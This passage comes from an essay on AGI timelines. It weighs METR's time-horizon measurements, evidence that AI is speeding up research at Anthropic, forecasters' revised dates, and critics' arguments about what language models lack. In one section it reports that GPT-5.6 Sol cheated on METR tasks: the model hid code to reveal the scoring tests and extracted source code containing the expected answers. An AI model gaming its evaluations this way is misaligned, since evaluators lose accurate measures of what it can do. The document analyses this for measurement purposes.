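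Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about eight points a year. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every seven or eight months at the earlier pace and every four months at the current one. This agrees well with METR's slower and faster rates, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule comes from the models that METR measured.

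The index is useful when METR has no reliable measurement of a new model. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's own version to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's study of Anthropic also used that version, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

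No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so the index can't produce a date without a further assumption. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same gain in capability, as each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Going from one hour to two and from one month to two are equal steps on METR's chart, but the second may be much harder, or much easier, than the first. This objection weakens claims that AI itself is "improving exponentially" more than it weakens forecasts about a particular length of task, provided that the trend continues.

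### Problems at the top of the scale

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, because a curve fitted almost entirely to successes could cross 50% nearly anywhere. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving METR without a firm upper limit. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Only five tasks in the suite took people 16 hours or longer.

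*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, shifting an extrapolated date by about five months at the four-month doubling time. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time itself.

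*How to game the METR plot* argues that, because METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the straight line on the chart. If this is right, the smoothness of the trend is less impressive than it looks, although models still have to solve more tasks for the line to rise.

Cheating became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard agent software. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to score it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these runs.

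Suppose, for example, that an agent attempts 16-hour tasks, solves 40% honestly and cheats on another 30%. If METR counts the cheating as failure, a curve with the β used earlier gives a horizon of ten hours. If it counts the cheating as success, the horizon is about 43 hours. The difference is two doublings, or eight months of progress at the recent rate. Counting cheating as failure seems right for measuring useful work, but it may understate ability if the agent could have solved some of those tasks honestly.

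### The 50% bar

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, and to setting the success threshold at 50%. Using human time has some support within METR's task suite, where the average success rate across models falls fairly regularly as tasks take humans longer. That pattern is weak evidence about other kinds of work, since a task that is quick for a person can be hard for a model.

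The second objection matters more to employers, because few would hire an accountant who gets half the accounts wrong. Requiring a higher success rate can greatly shorten the estimated task length. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, and the latter was about the same as for older models.

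Still, Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons double at almost the same rate, every 207 and 204 days. If that continues, models will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length a constant 2.3 doublings after they reach 50%, or about nine months later at the recent rate. Requiring 99% would add a much longer delay, and METR can't measure that horizon accurately without many more very short tasks. The 50% horizon is more useful for work that is easy to check, because a company can discard the failures and try again.

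### Tidy tasks and messy work

Witkin mainly objects that the tasks are unrealistic. Software scores them, no other people or agents get in the way, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Kwa and colleagues described these differences from real work themselves and tried to measure their effect. They rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

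That result suggests that messiness would delay automation but not stop it. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the experiment doesn't show how fast models improve at work that software can't score. In a follow-up, METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Another follow-up found exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

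How long a task takes also depends heavily on how familiar the person is with the work. When Kwa and colleagues took real tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Models performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A 12-hour horizon is therefore closer to 12 hours of work by a new freelancer than by an employee who has been on the project for years. If the employee were ten times as fast, the same work might take them little more than an hour.

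METR has also started measuring AI work in money, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, a person achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people spend 16 hours and $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The six AI models tested had budgets of up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

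The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. METR estimates that a person would have needed 16 and 24 hours to achieve those gains, which is a respectable result by the standard of the time-horizon chart. But the models' low expenditure horizons mean that people would have made better use of the larger budgets.

### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

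In November 2026 Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research. OpenAI had published how often its models succeeded on internal tasks of different lengths, and Google DeepMind had released similar data for one period. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

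He compared these figures with horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's, which implies roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI. He also calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Much of the gap may come from the difference between newcomers and insiders. If OpenAI counts the time its own researchers would need, METR's 5-to-18-fold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. Naam replies that the gap is much bigger than the tenfold difference people had expected. Messy requests and stricter standards could plausibly explain much of what remains, which would support his claim that tidy tests are a poor guide to how useful AI is now.

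A constant 33-fold gap would delay a milestone by only five doublings, which is 20 months at the recent rate or about three years at seven months per doubling. Naam accepts that exponential growth would overcome a constant gap. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted.

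Four months is a short period on which to base that conclusion. On METR's recent trend, the horizon would double only once in that time. Researchers may also give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate even for tasks of the same length. Another year of slow growth in OpenAI's internal horizon would be much stronger evidence for later AGI dates than the 33-fold gap is.

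In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses a chart by Naam to argue against a critic who inferred very short timelines from METR's trend and the Epoch index. METR's position is closer to Naam's than that dispute suggests. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and Naam credits it with trying to improve them.

METR's recent evaluations include work that depends on judgement. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget NanoGPT speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments. For the November update, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research, so anyone who extends the software trend to the automation of that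 research assumes that models will also acquire this kind of judgement.

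## AI that speeds up AI research, and the forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Under the scaling position, people keep doing the research that makes training more efficient, and efficiency keeps rising about threefold a year. The imminent position adds a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of that research, which produces better AI that can do still more of it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). It affects the forecast dates because a company with enough chips can run ten times as many copies of a model, but it can't hire ten times as many good researchers in a year.

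This feedback loop doesn't necessarily accelerate progress, though, because each efficiency gain uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Progress speeds up only if the extra research effort more than makes up for that difficulty.

### The feedback model

A simple growth model captures both effects:

growth rate of A = c × R^m × A^(−b)

- A is training efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply physical compute.
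- R is research effort.
- m measures how much extra effort speeds up progress.
- b measures how quickly further gains get harder to find.
- c is a constant that sets the units.

If people supply all the research effort, efficiency's growth rate stays steady only if R^m rises as fast as A^b. When m and b are both 1, research effort has to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling every year.

If AI supplies the effort instead, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(m−b). Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if m exceeds b. With b = 1, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if m = 1.2, and 1.23 times as long if m = 0.7.

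The table starts from a threefold gain per year, at which efficiency doubles every 7.6 months.

| With b = 1 | m = 1.2 | m = 1 | m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 4.3 months | 7.6 months | 17 months |
| Tenth doubling | 2.2 months | 7.6 months | 49 months |
| All ten (about a 1,000-fold gain) | 3.7 years | 6.3 years | 19 years |

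Even with m = 1.2, where the loop only just accelerates, a thousandfold gain takes almost four years. The imminent position therefore depends on either a much larger m or a sudden jump in research effort when AI becomes good enough to do the work.

In a July 2026 METR note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Four months later, METR published the first detailed outside evidence from within an AI company.

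### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR checked this claim from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, past efficiency gains, headcounts, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

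Most of the staff who worked on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, including three internal models that the public has never used. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed could move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative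 assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but credits AI with roughly 80% of the acceleration that remained by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

AI may be helping staff test more ideas. In the interviews, one researcher said that some experiments hadn't seemed worth a day or two of coding before, and that staff now test many more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Staff also voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.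 METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, ideas for better methods, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident in that conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Mowshowitz reports that the full version ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

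### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' output. She works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from both physical compute and efficiency. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at the old rate, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Her own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

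The second step accounts for researchers' need for compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. Tripling output with the same compute then takes nine times as much labour. Her range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes a gain in labour of 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the necessary gain would be about tenfold, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. She compares it to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes in the outside world.

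Anthropic's staff polls come close to her figure, at 12. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because METR (2026) had concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The amount of code merged is a more objective measure of output, but it is also ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa argued in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Slightly more than doubling productivity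 would be far too small a gain for Cotra's calculation, but Kwa's figure is a minimum and describes last spring's models.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cotra's second step also shows how the need for experiments weakens the feedback loop. If AI supplies labour but not chips, only half of research effort in her model grows with efficiency, so an m of 1.2 for all research effort becomes 0.6 for labour alone. With b = 1, each doubling would then take 1.32 times as long as the last, and the loop would slow down instead of accelerating.

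People who expect acceleration have two answers. Physical compute is still growing quickly for other reasons, and while that growth lasts, it would offset some of the slowdown. AI labour may also grow much faster than training efficiency, because a slightly better model can go from needing constant help to working alone. With m = 0.6 and b = 1, the loop would accelerate if labour doubled more than 1.67 times for each doubling of efficiency. The jump in the staff polls from about 6 to 12 within months would be a doubling of labour, but staff answered those polls with emoji, which is too imprecise a method to establish the value of an exponent.

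METR's November findings therefore don't answer the question in the paper that Whitfill and Cunningham introduced. They make it likely that AI is already a large input to AI research, at least at Anthropic. But METR's main figure compares only the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it. A single step up in pace fits both an accelerating loop and a large one-time gain in labour that diminishing returns will gradually wear away.

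Evidence that the pace kept rising after October 2025 without a matching rise in compute would be much more informative. METR reports signs that some growth rates have recently increased further. If the pace on the public index doubled again in 2027, that would be very hard to explain without strong feedback. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate while AI did far more of the research, that would suggest harder problems or scarce compute were offsetting most of the gain.

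### Other explanations for the speed-up

Some critics doubt that the pace doubled. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, but that Anthropic redacted everything in the analysis except the test scores. Brinsa adds that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

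Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests. Progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the comparison using public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

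nostalgebraist accepts the faster pace but doubts the cause. OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024 came with its switch to reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If AI were now doubling the pace again, the companies that had already made the switch should have sped up twice.

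This is a serious challenge to the 80% figure. METR argues that other causes may have started the acceleration but that AI is probably sustaining it. But OpenAI kept to its faster pace after 2024 for a long time before agents could have done much of the research, so a speed-up can last for other reasons. The redacted material may include good evidence against an explanation other than AI. Without it, readers have more reason to believe that Anthropic sped up than that AI caused most of the change.

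The choice of tests also matters. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. He guesses that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding skill is more relevant to a feedback loop. But both indexes leave out most of the work that software can't grade. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much slower progress on real tasks at OpenAI. He uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't released comparable figures.

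### Interested parties

Almost all the evidence comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever when METR published its findings, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors may value a company more if it seems close to self-improving AI. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of AI companies' models.

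Anthropic also had a reason to report a smaller speed-up. Under its safety policy, it is supposed to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time progress has dramatically accelerated. The policy defines this as capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public August report put the speed-up below 2x. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97x.

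METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic later said in a stock market filing that it had crossed the threshold. The figures are hard to dismiss as marketing because the company first understated the acceleration and then confirmed it. They could still be wrong for the reasons Ord and nostalgebraist give.

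Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also mentions METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### How much research AI does

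Anthropic tracks this limit with its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the models' judgement affects the result.

Those two figures are weak evidence of when the share will reach 100%. A straight line through them passes 50% in early 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, would pass 90% by about February 2027 if the first figure was 1%. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the easiest work came first. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

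OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first target. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The second target is much harder than extending the intern to longer tasks, because an automated researcher would also need to decide which tasks were worth doing.

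In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that second target. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, ended similarly.

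Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are now behind the best available. But the pattern matches McCandlish's account and METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Even if an AI chooses experiments badly, its ability to run any experiment is very valuable to a researcher with good judgment. The rejected papers are therefore only weak evidence against a doubled pace, but stronger evidence against forecasts in which companies stop needing human researchers within months.

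### Dates from company leaders

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei forecast Nobel-level models in one to two years, which means by January 2028 at the latest. At the same meeting, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be no later than 2027. He predicted that it would be smarter than all of humanity together in about 2030 or 2031. The next month, at a summit in India, Sam Altman said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

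These forecasts use different standards. Amodei's requires excellence in several fields, and Musk's could mean superiority at almost everything. Altman's is hard to test because there is no agreed way to add up intellectual capacity. Musk's record also counts against him, because in April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human within two years. None of the three gave a probability, and each leads a company that would benefit if investors believed him. Their dates are more useful as evidence of their companies' goals than as independent forecasts.

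### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, have published their reasoning and revised it several times. They forecast milestones on the way to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could replace the research staff too, meaning that the company would rather rely on SARs alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI.

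In the April 2025 scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The team's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

According to its February 2026 grading of *AI 2027*, measured progress in 2025 was very roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for the automated coder forward again by roughly a year and a half, largely because METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed. By August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, put the chance of a SAR before 2029 at 50%.

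METR's findings then overturned the assumption behind the December delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, the result is 1.7 when the increase is divided by multiplication and 1.8 when it is divided by addition.) That would put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

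On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group said a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the group thinks the industry should pause. The group named METR's findings as the largest reason for the change in its forecasts and checked the new dates with several methods.

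| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains in labour that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated work | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the team's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

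The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their productivity, or the company's index overstates progress, several of the dates will be too early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic. They also say they published quickly and may have made mistakes, though they think errors are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

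A forecaster who gave a large speed-up a 4% chance would need evidence 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one to reach even odds. METR's range goes down to 1.3 and critics have a reasonable case for 1.4, so the published evidence may fall short of that. The team instead concludes that its model was wrong, which is fair given how surprised it was. But that means the full model's February 2027 date comes from a small, extreme set of runs in a model the team no longer trusts, so the simpler extrapolations deserve more weight.

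Shlegeris also changed his mind, and now gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already expected something similar. He points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. If someone moves their forecast from 2030 to 2027 after METR's findings, the change mostly shows how much the findings surprised them and isn't separate evidence that AGI is near.

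A SAR in 2027 might also not be AGI, since it could be superb at AI research and still fail at many other jobs. The group expects TED-AI to follow soon after because SARs would do the remaining research. In Cotra's model, ten times as much labour with the same compute raises total research effort 3.2-fold. Even with m = 0.7, efficiency would at first grow 2.2 times as fast, but with b = 1 that advantage would fade as ideas became harder to find. If the missing abilities needed only a year or two of research at the faster pace, TED-AI could still arrive by 2029. If they needed slow experiments or much more physical compute, a company might have superhuman AI researchers for years before it had AGI.

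## What critics say language models lack

Superhuman AI researchers would lead quickly to AGI only if more research of the current kind can supply the abilities that language models still lack. Many researchers doubt that it can. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Critics usually rely on a few arguments, most of them old enough that predictions based on them can now be checked.

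### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that their errors compound because they write answers one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens is almost never right. In talks from 2023, LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

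If he was right, models should become less accurate as they write more. But the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 became more accurate when they wrote thousands of extra tokens before answering. His algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent, and they turned out not to be. A model can detect a wrong step and go back to an earlier one. If a check catches a share *c* of the errors and the model redoes those steps, the chance that a step is wrong and stays uncorrected falls from *e* to about e(1 − c).

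| Share of errors caught | 1,000 steps all right | 10,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

With checking, the probability of success still decays exponentially, but much more slowly. The strength of LeCun's argument therefore depends on how good the checking is, which varies enormously between kinds of work. Software can check a proof almost perfectly. A model that checks its own business plan may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

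The assumption that errors are independent also fails, sometimes to the models' disadvantage. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models long chains of very simple steps and found that they made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but training them to reason before answering largely did.

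METR's data allow a rough test of LeCun's formula on whole tasks. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, a model's 80% time horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was a sixth to a quarter, so success declines more gradually on long tasks than the formula implies. This may be partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which would make average success decline more gradually even if each task followed the formula.

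### What text leaves out

LeCun also argues that text omits most of what people know about the physical world, because nobody bothers to write it down. By watching and touching things, a child learns that solid objects don't pass through each other. He thinks that intelligent planning needs a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of an agent's possible actions, and that predicting text is a poor way to acquire one.

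Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. Text apparently contains enough indirect evidence to answer them, though answering a question about a sliding cup is far short of being able to catch one.

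Experiments on small models give mixed evidence about what models learn from prediction. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal signals. When they altered those signals to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

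In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi rides in New York. It gave valid routes nearly every time, but the street map implied by those routes included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, the model's accuracy dropped to 67%. A model can evidently predict well from a faulty map until something unusual happens. That is a serious weakness in a system that has to work unsupervised, but it isn't a complete lack of a world model.

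People who are blind from birth grow up with normal intelligence, although they miss nearly all of the visual data that LeCun compares with internet text. This weakens his comparison, because the amount of data can't be what matters most. He could answer that blind children still learn by touching and moving things. On that view, language models lack interaction, which developers already use to train agents, although mostly with software.

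The unresolved dispute is about video. LeCun thinks that a model that must predict every detail wastes capacity on unpredictable ones, such as how leaves will move, so his proposed replacement predicts abstract summaries instead. If he is right, how much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Present methods probably couldn't produce a robot with an athlete's skill, but the limitation might hardly affect an AI that prepares tax returns.

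### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first, which would explain why they do so well on tests but make silly mistakes in ordinary use.

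A common reply is that evolution gives people a head start. On this view, a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours should be compared with a pretrained model that learns a task from a few examples in its prompt, with pretraining standing in for evolution. Sutskever accepts some of this for vision and movement. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically, and people still learn them from much less data than models need. That seems right, though it leaves open whether the inefficiency matters once a company has paid for the training.

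In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, and introduced the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test for it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers shouldn't help much.

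Large language models did badly on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark for years. GPT-4o still scored about 5% in 2024, and Chollet argued that such models mainly retrieve and recombine memorised patterns. OpenAI's o3 then scored over 75% that December. Chollet called it a real breakthrough and credited the model's search through possible lines of reasoning more than its pretraining.

Two harder tests followed. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses grids with several interacting rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The score for each level measures efficiency by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%.

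| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | spring 2025 | o3 | about 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
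| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published both Astra results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the other lets Astra use features OpenAI designed for managing its context, which is what the model keeps in view as the record of the game grows. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models.

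The 99.9% score seems more relevant to whether an LLM-style system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, because such a system includes its tools and a human player also has a working memory. Even the lower score may be closer to human performance than it looks, since an agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than a person would score about 63%.

The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI, which is sensible, because the games are short and have fixed rules. Companies have also been able to practise on similar games since the format became public, and some of the rise from 0.5% in six months may reflect that practice. None of the three tests measures how much training a model needed beforehand, so the results don't refute Sutskever's complaint. Chollet's original claim, that language models can't cope with rules they haven't seen, is now hard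 to defend for LLM-style systems that reason and use tools.

### Learning on the job

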